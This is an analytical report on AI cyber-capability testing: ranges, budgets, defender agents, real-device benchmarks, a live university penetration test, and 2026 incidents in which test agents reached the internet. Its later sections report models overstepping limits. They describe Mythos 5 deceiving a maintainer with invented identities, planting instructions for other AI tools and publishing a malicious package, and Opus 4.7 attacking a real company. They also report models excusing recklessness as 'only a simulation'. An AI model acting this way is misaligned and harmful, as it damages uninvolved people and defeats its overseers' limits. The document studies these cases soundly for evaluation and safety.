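The rise from 3 to 6 successes in ten attempts is weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger. A model that succeeds 45% of the time would succeed 3 times or fewer in about a quarter of ten-attempt tests, and 6 times or more in another quarter. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence, because the older checkpoint hadn't solved that range.

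By the summer, finishing The Last Ones was no longer unusual. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that four publicly released closed models had done it, and the best two finished in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release for anyone to download, finished once in 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average.

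### Stuck in the office

The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, before its skill at attacking industrial equipment could make a difference. AISI therefore warned against concluding from this failure that the model was bad at such attacks.

The newer checkpoint's three successes show that it could handle the industrial part when it reached it, but they don't show whether the older one could have. Testers could test this by starting the agent further along, as OpenAI once did by supplying memory addresses that its earlier models couldn't work out. An attacker who had help with the office network, or had already got through it, would be in the same position.

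It can be hard to tell why an agent stops at a given step. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) notes that the agent may lack the skill for that step or may be unable to keep a long operation organised. A short exercise containing only that step would help distinguish between these explanations.

### One hundred million tokens

Agents may also stop because they run out of budget. AISI allowed 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) per attempt on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached this limit, so AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

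AISI limits models to only 2.5 million tokens on its shorter tasks, which each test a particular skill, when it uses them to measure progress over time. AISI acknowledges that this artificially lowers the scores, but keeps the limit because the best models would otherwise solve nearly everything, leaving nothing to compare. Even with the limit, the newer Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time.

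*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of larger inference compute budgets on seven benchmarks, including The Last Ones and a set of 71 CTF tasks. Newer models usually made better use of a large budget, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A fixed small budget can therefore underestimate each new generation by more than the last, and make progress look slower than it is. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the score at every budget instead of a single score.

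A small budget can hide a difference between models. On The Last Ones, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, while Opus 4.6 went on to average 16 steps. The two models would have scored about the same on a test that ended at step 11.

AISI's budget is also small compared with what a serious criminal could spend. AISI estimated that 100 million tokens, at advertised prices, cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model.

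But a bigger budget may help less in a real attack than on an undefended range, because a longer attempt on a monitored network costs more money and also gives the defenders more time to notice it.

### Nobody watching

When AISI published the results, it noted that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools and that agents weren't penalized for setting off alerts. In the later report with CAISI, it added that The Last Ones contains an intentional attack path. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks to which it already had access, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

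The agents' behaviour is also hard to interpret because alerts carry no penalty. An agent that triggers many alerts may be incapable of stealth, or it may have chosen the fastest method because it had no reason to avoid detection.

In February 2026, OpenAI acknowledged similar limitations in its own range. The range did not represent a hardened target, which would have defences and monitoring that could disrupt an attack in progress. It also had less "noise" than a real network, meaning fewer of the irrelevant details and distractions that build up over years of use. This made the best attack route easier to find. AISI's caveats are mostly about detection, but noise makes an attack harder even when nobody is monitoring the network.

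One way for a model to reach OpenAI's High risk category in cybersecurity is to automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. The range had no such targets, so even a perfect score couldn't establish this ability. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High anyway, as a precaution, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber evaluations and the company couldn't rule the ability out. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), after GPT-6 Astra attacked a complete browser and a hardened operating system, OpenAI concluded that the model had crossed the higher Critical threshold. Those targets were individual pieces of software, not a company network with people watching it.

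An undefended range is better for ruling out an ability than for confirming it. If an agent with a generous budget can't get through an undefended network, it probably can't get through a similar one with defenders. Now that several models finish The Last Ones, the range is much less useful for this purpose.

### Adding a defender

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who had criticised conventional ranges as static, tested what happens when a second AI agent defends the network. The attacker was always an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6. In one set of experiments, it had an hour to collect flags from a network of 6 machines or one of 30. These are the results with Opus 4.6 as the defender too:

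| Defence | Flags captured, 6 machines | Flags captured, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender, guarding one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30, depending on the machine |
| A separate defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender in control of every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Guarding one machine made little difference, because the attacker usually found the same flaw on another. Defenders that covered the whole network stopped the attack completely. But on the 30-machine network, they did this by blocking so much traffic that nobody could reach any of the servers, which would have stopped a company from operating.

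The experiment measured flags, timing and cost. It had no equivalent of iCTF's automatic checker, so a defender could have got a perfect score by unplugging everything. The zeros in the table therefore probably overstate what a defender could achieve while keeping the company running.

The team also used two professional exercises from CYBER RANGES, which supplies them to governments and armed forces. In these exercises, the defender got a map of the network, the administrators' passwords and a 30-minute head start.

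In the first exercise, set in a simulated company network with no defender, the attacker took full control of 11 of the 13 machines it found in just over four hours. Against an Opus 4.6 defender, it took control of 6 in about twelve hours, but these still included the system that managed the company's accounts. The defender had changed the account passwords but left a factory password on the monitoring system, where the attacker found a record of the new passwords.

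The drop from 11 machines to 6 may not be due to the defender, because an earlier undefended attempt also took only 6, after some machines crashed. The extra eight hours are better evidence that the defender hindered the attack, although they come from a single run.

A smaller model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker in about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6. The faster detection did not help, because alias2-mini then accidentally locked itself out of its own computer, and the attacker again took over 11 machines.

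The second exercise had two organisations with about 15 machines between them. Without a defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over both. With Opus 4.6 defending, the attacker took over nothing in almost seven hours. Opus 4.6 noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the remaining six hours failing to get around the block. An undefended range can't show how an agent copes with being detected and contained.

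However, the 48 hours and the seven hours aren't a fair comparison. In the shortest undefended session, about four hours long, the attacker took 3 machines. The defender may well have prevented something similar, but the attack it faced was shorter than the one that had taken everything.

The defender alias2-mini put many of its protections in the wrong places, yet the attacker took nothing in more than four and a half hours. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute this mostly to protections the network already had, such as strong passwords. But those were presumably there during the undefended sessions too, so chance may explain some of the difference between the defended and undefended results.

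Several of the paper's authors work for CYBER RANGES, which has a commercial interest in more elaborate exercises. Still, the experiments make a convincing case that a defender can change the outcome, though they don't show by how much. Some attackers, when blocked, attacked the exercise's own infrastructure and the defender's computer, so the team had to forbid this explicitly. Isolation may therefore matter more in a defended range, because an agent that can't make progress has more reason to look for other targets.

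### Decoys and false doors

Simulated networks can also include obstacles that don't need an opponent, such as decoy machines. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on eight ranges containing 156 machines, 113 of which were decoys that played no part in the intended attack. Some ranges also had antivirus software, a defender agent, or honeypots, which are fake services meant to attract intruders. The attacking agents received only the address of an entry point and had to break in themselves. The test therefore included part of the work of gaining initial access, but there were no employees to deceive.

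GPT-5.5 did best, completing an average of 31.7% of the tasks over three attempts. Its average rose to 46.3% when the prompt named specific weaknesses and included other hints. A network map without those details gave several agents limited help.

The agents wasted much effort on machines with nothing to exploit. They also broke into a company's internal wiki but didn't search it properly for the passwords that would have taken them further. An experienced human attacker would have known to do so. The wasted effort supports OpenAI's suspicion that a tidy range makes an attack easier, since a range without decoys couldn't have exposed this problem.

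Antivirus software was less of an obstacle. When it deleted an agent's file, the agent could alter the file and quickly get back in. But the agents repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs, which could have revealed them in a real attack.

Liu and colleagues didn't run the same ranges without the defences, so we can't tell from their results how much the defences lowered the scores. GPT-5.5's 31.7% also can't be compared with its 3 successes in 10 on The Last Ones, because of their limits of two hours and 500 steps. The benchmark doesn't address one of Ghanem's complaints either, since it doesn't test attacks on Windows domains, which many companies use to manage accounts and computers.

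Skill at moving through networks and skill at avoiding detection don't necessarily improve together. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a set of simulated network attacks, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 94%, but only 52% on evasion, up from 51%.

### A network with no planted route

In April, AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not separate the best models. It then built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence authority. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports results from the hardest so far.

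Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers didn't deliberately build in an attack path. Both Astra models took it over in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so these results measure capability and don't show whether the public versions would carry out the same attacks.

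Zero Energy therefore has no guaranteed solution, unlike contest puzzles and The Last Ones. The Astra models found paths that AISI hadn't placed on purpose. The network's builders had tried to secure it but still left ways in, as happens in real companies.

However, stronger controls and an active defender test different abilities. A firewall rule stays the same until somebody changes it, so an agent can keep looking for a way around it until its budget runs out. A defender might end the attack after the agent's first mistake. Without a defender, a network with stronger controls and no planted route still doesn't test whether an agent can avoid that mistake.

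*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. That seems reasonable even without knowing how the models would perform against active defenders, because many organisations don't have any.

### Real networks without defenders

The Last Ones may be more realistic than its omissions suggest. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that real attacks are much simpler than most contest puzzles because criminals want easy money, not a challenge. Opportunistic attackers can still exploit many flaws that have been public for years. If the likely victim is a small firm with old software and nobody watching the logs, adding a skilled defender would make the range less realistic.

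Better-protected organisations also have weaknesses they don't know about. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several models to examine a test version of AISI's own research platform, which runs in a defended cloud environment. They found several real problems, including a configuration error that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The staff had permission to look, so the exercise is better evidence of how common such gaps are than of whether an agent could exploit one unnoticed.

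The argument justifies using The Last Ones to assess the danger to small, neglected networks, and AISI worded its conclusion about Mythos Preview in those terms. Estimating how many companies are exposed would also require a survey of how many have networks like this one, which testing on another range wouldn't reveal.

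## FrontierCyber and a live university network: tests on real systems

Zero Energy had no planted route, but AISI still built the network and decided what went into it. Testers can instead use systems that other people built for other purposes. They can bring a real phone or database into the laboratory, or run the agent on a network that people are using. Both options include obstacles that puzzles and simulated networks leave out, but they make the results harder to repeat and interpret.

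### Real devices, fixed starting points

In June 2026, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers, released *FrontierCyber*, a benchmark of real systems. Each challenge has an environment, an objective and a configuration. The environment is the system under attack, such as a physical phone with ordinary apps, a router or a database. The objective is the result the agent must achieve, such as reading a protected file. The configuration sets the agent's starting position, tools, information and budget. In one challenge, the agent starts from a phone app with no special permissions and has to obtain a file from the phone's downloads folder. A hidden flag or marker shows whether it succeeded.

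The testers don't plant a flaw or tell the agent where to look, and where possible they leave the normal defences on. They can also reset the devices, so every model starts from the same state with the same goal.

Network isolation can't stop a model from using code it remembers from training, but testing without planted flaws helps with this problem. In a separate test, Irregular asked GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, to find flaws that the testers had inserted into open-source programs. Remembered code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Sometimes it supplied an early clue, and sometimes it only supported what the model had already found. A model that remembers the original program may notice an inserted flaw because the code has changed. An undiscovered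 flaw is also in the original, so the same comparison wouldn't reveal it.

Some FrontierCyber challenges involve an undiscovered flaw, while others use an old version of a program with a published flaw and test whether the agent can turn it into a working attack. Irregular marks the published-flaw challenges separately, but its totals for GPT-6 Astra combine both kinds.

FrontierCyber's systems aren't always complete. In one challenge that Astra solved, Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, so the attack wouldn't have been enough to take over an ordinary copy of the browser. FrontierCyber also doesn't yet penalise agents for setting off alerts, though Irregular mentions such a penalty as a possible extension.

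### Estimating the difficulty

A tester who plants a flaw knows roughly how hard it is to find. With a real phone, nobody knows beforehand what the solution is, or whether an agent could find one under the test conditions.

Irregular therefore predicts each challenge's difficulty before any model attempts it, based on factors such as how closely experts have examined the software, how often flaws have turned up in it, what access the agent starts with and how strong the mitigations are. It sorts the challenges into four bands, Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite, and later checks its predictions against the models' results.

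Partial credit makes failures more informative. Irregular places markers in the system that show how far an agent got. For example, a phone's web browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are installed. Irregular installs an app with an unusual name, and if that name appears in the reasoning of an agent confined to the browser, the agent has probably obtained information it shouldn't have. It may have found a new flaw even if it never reaches the objective. Experts review these cases with help from an AI grader, but a full solution still requires proof from the system itself.

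### A fix published 55 minutes earlier

Real software keeps changing, so Irregular reports results for a dated snapshot, which records the challenges, software versions, settings and scoring rules. Irregular warns that even runs on the same snapshot aren't comparable if one takes place in June and the other in September. Someone may have published one of the flaws in between, which would make the later model's task easier.

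Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a run in which the model looked through the target's public code repository and noticed a bug fix that the developers had merged 55 minutes before the run began. The installed version didn't have the fix. Sol suspected that the bug affected security, worked out an attack and finished the challenge five hours after the merge. The developers released the repaired version four days later.

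An hour earlier, or with an older copy of the repository and no way to update it, the agent would have had to find the flaw by itself. Its success is good evidence about attackers who watch for new fixes, as real attackers can, but much weaker evidence about finding flaws without a fix to work from.

### One model, three suites

Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol on two other suites as well. The table counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once.

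| Suite | What the agent faces | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Challenges, medium and hard | Short tasks with a single objective | 22 of 22 |
| CyScenarioBench | Long attacks on simulated organisations | 7 of 11 |
| FrontierCyber | Real software and devices | 19 of 197 |

The long scenarios are more elaborate than most ranges. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, they include monitoring tools that respond to the attacker and simulated employees whom the agent can try to deceive. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't learn the answers. It concedes that no simulation fully reproduces the defences and people of a real organisation.

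The suites differ in too many ways besides realism to conclude that it cut Sol's score from 100% to 10%. An Atomic Challenge has a narrow goal, while a scenario requires many steps in the right order. In FrontierCyber, the agent may have to find a flaw that professional researchers have missed for years, but a completely artificial puzzle could be just as hard. The 22 short tasks exclude their suite's easy ones, but "hard" in that suite and "Hard" in FrontierCyber have no common scale.

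The comparison does show that success on short tasks isn't enough to predict success on the others. Earlier results support this. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.2-Codex did well on short tasks but completed none of the scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 solved some short tasks but no scenarios or FrontierCyber challenges, although it made partial progress on both. Irregular considered GLM-5.2's technical skill on short tasks comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which did better on the scenarios.

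Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded also makes Sol look more reliable than it was. Its average success rate across attempts was 28% on the scenarios and 56% on the short tasks that required it to avoid detection.

To measure the effect of realism, testers would have to change only one feature of a target, as ExploitGym did with mitigations. FrontierCyber could support a similar experiment. Once one model has found a flaw in a phone, testers could tell other models where it is and see how many then complete the attack.

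### GPT-6 Astra and the difficulty bands

In September 2026, Irregular reported results for GPT-6 Astra on a newer snapshot, and also ran Sol on that snapshot. OpenAI had published Sol's earlier results by band in the GPT-5.6 system card.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol, earlier snapshot | GPT-5.6 Sol, newer snapshot | GPT-6 Astra, newer snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 of 44 (11%) | 14% | 63% |
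| Medium | 10 of 77 (13%) | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 4 of 67 (6%) | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 of 9 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| All | 19 of 197 (10%) | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

Astra solved about two and a half times as many challenges as Sol on the same snapshot. Comparing Astra's 38% with Sol's original 10% would overstate the improvement as nearly fourfold.

The predicted difficulties were not very accurate. On the newer snapshot, Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular reasonably says that any single prediction may be wrong and that capability should be judged across the whole suite. But these results are averages over whole bands, so the Medium and Hard labels apparently didn't separate easier challenges from harder ones for these models. A claim that a model has "reached the Hard level" would mean little until Irregular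 adjusts the bands.

The Elite results are at least consistent with the label, but there are only seven challenges. A model with a 20% chance of solving each one would fail all seven about one time in five. Some of the challenges may also be impossible.

On the short tasks, by contrast, Astra solved 20 of 22, two fewer than Sol had in its first evaluation. Since Astra averaged 100% on the tasks about networks and exploits, both failures must have been on tasks about avoiding detection. A tester who saw only this count would have missed a large improvement in attacking real systems.

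Irregular saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's experts did in their tests on a complete browser and a hardened operating system. Astra had web access in those tests, whereas OpenAI says that Irregular reported testing without public internet access. The targets also differed, so it isn't clear how much the isolation mattered. Still, the different results are a good reason not to treat Irregular's negative result as a limit on what Astra can do.

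### Ten professionals on a university network

A laboratory phone has no owner or surrounding organisation. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) went further by testing agents on the computer science networks of a large research university. These networks had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnetworks, five of which were accessible only through the university's private connection. The researchers didn't add or remove machines for the test, so most of what an agent examined was there for unrelated reasons.

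Lin and colleagues recruited ten cybersecurity professionals, paid each $2,000 and asked each for at least ten hours of work. They built an agent system called ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other agents, with up to eight running at once in this study. A separate module tries to reproduce each flaw before ARTEMIS reports it. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but they scored only the first ten.

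Testing on a working network required stricter supervision than testing in a sandbox. A researcher watched each agent throughout and could stop it, while a member of the university's IT department monitored the network. The rules banned destructive actions, attempts to deceive people, and any contact with machines outside the agreed list. No agent broke these rules. The university fixed the reported flaws before the paper was published.

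The better version of ARTEMIS, which used several models, came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its 11 submitted findings were valid. The ranking added points for technical difficulty and for the seriousness of each flaw. ARTEMIS would have come third on technical difficulty alone and second on seriousness alone. The professional who came first had studied the outside of the network before the official start.

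A version that used only GPT-5 also submitted 11 findings, but just 6 were valid and new. It still scored higher than half the professionals. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no invalid findings. In one mistake, the agents reported a successful login when the server had sent them back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed. Most of the professionals found a serious flaw that required working with a graphical display, and ARTEMIS missed it. But ARTEMIS got into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers refused to load its page.

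The researchers also ran ARTEMIS on Cybench, so its results on contest puzzles can be compared with those on the live network. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS solved only slightly more of the Cybench tasks (48.6%) than the simpler agent that came with the benchmark (45.9%), also using GPT-5. On the live network, with the same model, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 points and the simpler agent scored 19.4. A likely reason for the larger gap is that the simpler agent stopped after less than two hours, whereas ARTEMIS could keep working by saving summaries and starting new sessions. An agent has little opportunity to benefit from this on a short puzzle.

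Each agent ran only once, so the exact ranking could easily change in a repeat, and all of these models are now well out of date. The study is better evidence of what Cybench failed to detect than of how today's agents compare with professionals.

### Hints on a real network

Lin and colleagues then chose four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. They tested the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS on each flaw at five levels of help, from little more than the machine's address to a strong hint, and allowed up to two hours per level. It found every flaw at least once. They conclude that ARTEMIS had more trouble recognising a flaw than exploiting it.

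Helper files obscure the same distinction in a sealed test. When the hints were weak, ARTEMIS often reported a minor issue on the right machine and moved on. It would have looked considerably more capable on a benchmark that names the flaw. But the experiment was small, and chance evidently played a part, because ARTEMIS found one flaw with a weak hint and missed it with a stronger one.

### Cost

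The paper's summary compares $18 an hour for some versions of ARTEMIS with $60 an hour for a professional. The $18 version had only 6 valid findings. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the cost of the people who watched the agents.

Even so, some attackers may prefer the cheaper version. At those hourly rates, it cost about $30 per valid finding over ten hours of work, compared with about $66 for the better version. The cheaper version's findings were less serious on average, and somebody would have to sort out the false ones. But a criminal who needs only one way in can tolerate more mistakes than a company that hires a penetration tester and wants a reliable report.

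### Defenders who stood aside

The university had real defences, including firewalls on its machines and intrusion detection on the more sensitive systems. But the IT staff knew about the test and manually approved flagged actions that they would normally have stopped.

Letting the attackers continue was a reasonable precaution in a study meant to compare skills without disrupting a university. But it means the second-place result applies to a network where the defenders didn't intervene. The professionals had the same advantage, so the comparison between people and agents may still be fair. It would be unfair if the agents set off more alarms, as they might with several working at once. Testers could recover some of the lost information by recording each action the staff would have blocked and working out where the attack would have ended.

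The rules also prohibited deceiving people, which is part of real attacks, and the professionals received accounts with a student's permissions. Some simulations are more complete in these respects than the live network was. CyScenarioBench has imitation employees, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues let a defender fight back.

### What realism costs

Nobody can repeat the university study exactly, because the staff have fixed the flaws and the network has presumably changed in other ways since. If a newer agent found fewer flaws there, it might be weaker, or there might be fewer left to find.

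The total number of flaws is also unknown. The ten professionals found 49 between them, but apart from two that most of them found, nearly every flaw was found by only one or two people. With so little overlap, there are probably many more flaws that none of them noticed. ARTEMIS's 9 valid findings therefore can't be expressed as a percentage of the total, as a Cybench score can.

Testers have more control in FrontierCyber than on a live university network because they can reset a phone. But they can't make a published flaw secret again, and the number of challenges depends on which devices are available. GPT-5.5 attempted 12 Elite challenges, and Sol attempted 9.

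Irregular responsibly withholds details of new flaws while the makers repair them, so outsiders can't inspect the solutions or judge whether a challenge belonged in the Hard band. They have to rely on Irregular, which sells evaluations and benefits if customers believe that older tests no longer suffice. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* calls the company a trusted partner to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models it tests. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the company also ran the misconfigured tests in which AI models broke into real companies' systems.

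Its criticism of older tests is probably right anyway. Public benchmarks no longer separate the best models, and AISI, which doesn't sell tests, found the same with its own ranges. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes a founder of the security company Armadin who considers the benchmarks useless, though Armadin also has a commercial interest.

Testers may be able to recover some of the lost control. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde and Mendes (2026) propose testing agents on complex targets for which experts keep a list of known flaws. The testers run each agent several times, compare its reports with the list, and update the list as they learn more about the target. The agent can find flaws in any order, and the testers can still score it. Conde and Mendes, who work for the security company Ethiack, have published their list so that others can repeat the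 work. An agent with internet access might find it, which is the same problem Cybench had with published solutions.

Lin and colleagues suggest building copies of real environments that testers can run repeatedly. A copy would keep the odd mix of old servers and forgotten settings that makes a real network hard to search. It would also need believable users and traffic. The Lincoln team's air base shows how easily a copy can differ from the original without its builders noticing. Testers with access to both could run the same agents on the live network and the copy before relying on the copy alone.

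## When tests were connected to the internet in 2026

Several tests in 2026 gave agents access to outside systems without the close supervision used in the university study. AISI deliberately put its agents online, while Anthropic mistakenly believed its models were offline and had told them so. In both cases, agents acted against real people or organisations. These safety failures are also useful evidence about test design, because some of this behaviour would have been impossible in a sealed range.

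### Seven models on an open connection

In July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new range with an existing one. It isolated the agents from its own internal systems but gave them open internet access to make the tests more realistic and let the agents download tools. It also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test machines. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour and searched the records of all 122. It found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2.

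In the most serious case, Mythos 5 began with permitted methods, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). When these failed, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It treated the project as connected to its target without properly checking. It invented identities to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who approve changes to the project. It also sent messages to other real people and planted instructions for their AI tools to find. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

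### Deception and supply chains

An isolated test network has no strangers for an agent to deceive and no public software projects for it to tamper with. Tampering with such a project is called a supply-chain attack, because it can reach everyone who later installs the software. An agent can't attempt one on an isolated network, so its score is the same whether it would be good at such attacks, bad at them or unwilling to try.

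AISI's cyber team already considered people using AI to deceive others with fraudulent emails a well-established danger. But Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered what the agent did in July its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

The incident is better evidence of willingness than of skill, since the attempts to deceive people failed. AISI says that several attempts failed only narrowly and that the outcome depended on human vigilance. But one failed campaign isn't enough to estimate a success rate, and it would be irresponsible to repeat the campaign on more maintainers to get one.

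Internet access may have lowered Mythos 5's score on the range. In the most serious run, it kept pursuing the open-source project until it reached its token limit. Without internet access, it might have used those tokens on the simulated network.

The open connection also meant that the runs weren't independent, because AISI couldn't reset the internet between runs the way testers can reset a sealed range. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access credential that another company's agent had left in public.

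Mythos 5 acted outside the scope in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models didn't do so in any of their 44 runs. Mythos 5 also stood out in later simulations, so it was probably more inclined to act outside the scope than the other models, but the exact rates mean little because one run could influence the next.

### Instructions that ruled out the solution

Some of the agents had also received faulty prompts. As XenoSpectrum explains, the instructions for some challenges declared a network off limits although the intended solution went through it. Mythos 5 received such instructions in 10 runs, and in 7 of them it tried to attack the forbidden network. (These aren't the same 10 runs as those with actions on the real internet.)

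Only an agent that ignored the faulty prompt could solve the challenge in the intended way, so a low score in these runs might reflect obedience instead of a lack of skill. In a sealed range, the same error could have affected only the score.

AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more "creative" and more transgressive solutions. It only partly blames the prompts, because in some runs the agent went out of scope despite having the instructions it needed. The prompts named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but according to OpenAI, they also didn't explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet.

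AISI couldn't be certain when an agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it thought it was in a fictional scenario, and described the evidence in August as mixed. This matters for interpreting the test because an agent that thinks a maintainer is a character in an exercise may behave differently from one that knows it is writing to a person.

### Told that they were offline

In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, across three incidents, a model had broken into real organisations' systems.

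All the runs were capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks in environments built by Irregular. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where to look for the flag.

The most damaging case involved four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get the flag from its fictional target, found a real company with almost the same name and attacked that company instead. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry, and 15 outside systems installed it before the registry removed it. An internal research model lost contact with its target, searched for alternatives and broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped when it identified the company as real.

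Anthropic's first search had missed some records, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it went on to attack a third party. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking, and found no other cases as serious.

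Dividing the seven runs by 141,006 doesn't give the chance that a model will misbehave online, because the larger figure counts runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, whether or not it did. Most of those runs presumably had a working target, so the model had no reason to look elsewhere.

### What the real targets added

These runs included parts of an attack that sealed tests usually supply or leave out. The internal research model had to find its own victim and scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it got into one. Mythos 5 spent most of its session trying to get an account with the software registry, which had checks to keep out automated users. On a range whose imitation registry accepted every upload, Mythos 5 would have reached the same point much sooner, and its attack would have looked easier than it was.

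Not all of the real targets were difficult, however. Anthropic says the models used basic methods and exploited no complex vulnerabilities. By the time of the July report, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations in it, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The registry, by contrast, removed the malicious package in less than an hour.

This partly supports the argument that an undefended range can resemble a real victim. But these organisations aren't a representative sample, because Anthropic was looking for successful break-ins. The thousands of systems that the research model scanned without getting in might give a very different impression.

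The score alone would not have revealed most of this. The Mythos 5 run timed out, so a program that only checked for the flag would have recorded an ordinary failure. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

### Explaining away the evidence

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It had told the models that everything was simulated, and Mythos 5 kept repeating this in its reasoning. In September, Anthropic revised that account, concluding that the models had disregarded or misread evidence that they were online, and that it had relied too heavily on what they said they believed.

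To test this, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly said so in only three cases, about 1%. The model could evidently recognise the signs, but not while it was pursuing the task.

Anthropic also added evidence that the internet was real and replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its surroundings might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the evidence. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when told explicitly that it was contacting a live machine on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated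 alternative in 22% of replays.

Opus 4.7 instead recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that it had agreed to take part. In the unmodified replays, the model kept engaging with the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference, but adding a notice forbidding access cut the rate to 23%. The remaining activity was almost entirely reading data.

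The most encouraging part of the July report was the research model's decision to stop, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of cases. The original decision was therefore weak evidence of good judgement, just as capturing one flag is weak evidence that a model can carry out an attack reliably.

These experiments also have limits, because other language models graded most of the results and every replay began with a record of the model already doing what Anthropic wanted to study. But the comparisons between versions of the same replay are fairly convincing, because any bias in the grader should affect all versions similarly.

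### Habits learned in artificial settings

Anthropic suggests that the models readily believed they were in a simulation partly because much of their training takes place in simulated environments, where that belief is correct. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training runs, the model justified reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that the website or program was only a mock-up. A model that learns this habit may apply it whenever it is unsure whether its environment is real. Anthropic hasn't established that this caused the incidents, and the behaviour became less common during Mythos 5's training.

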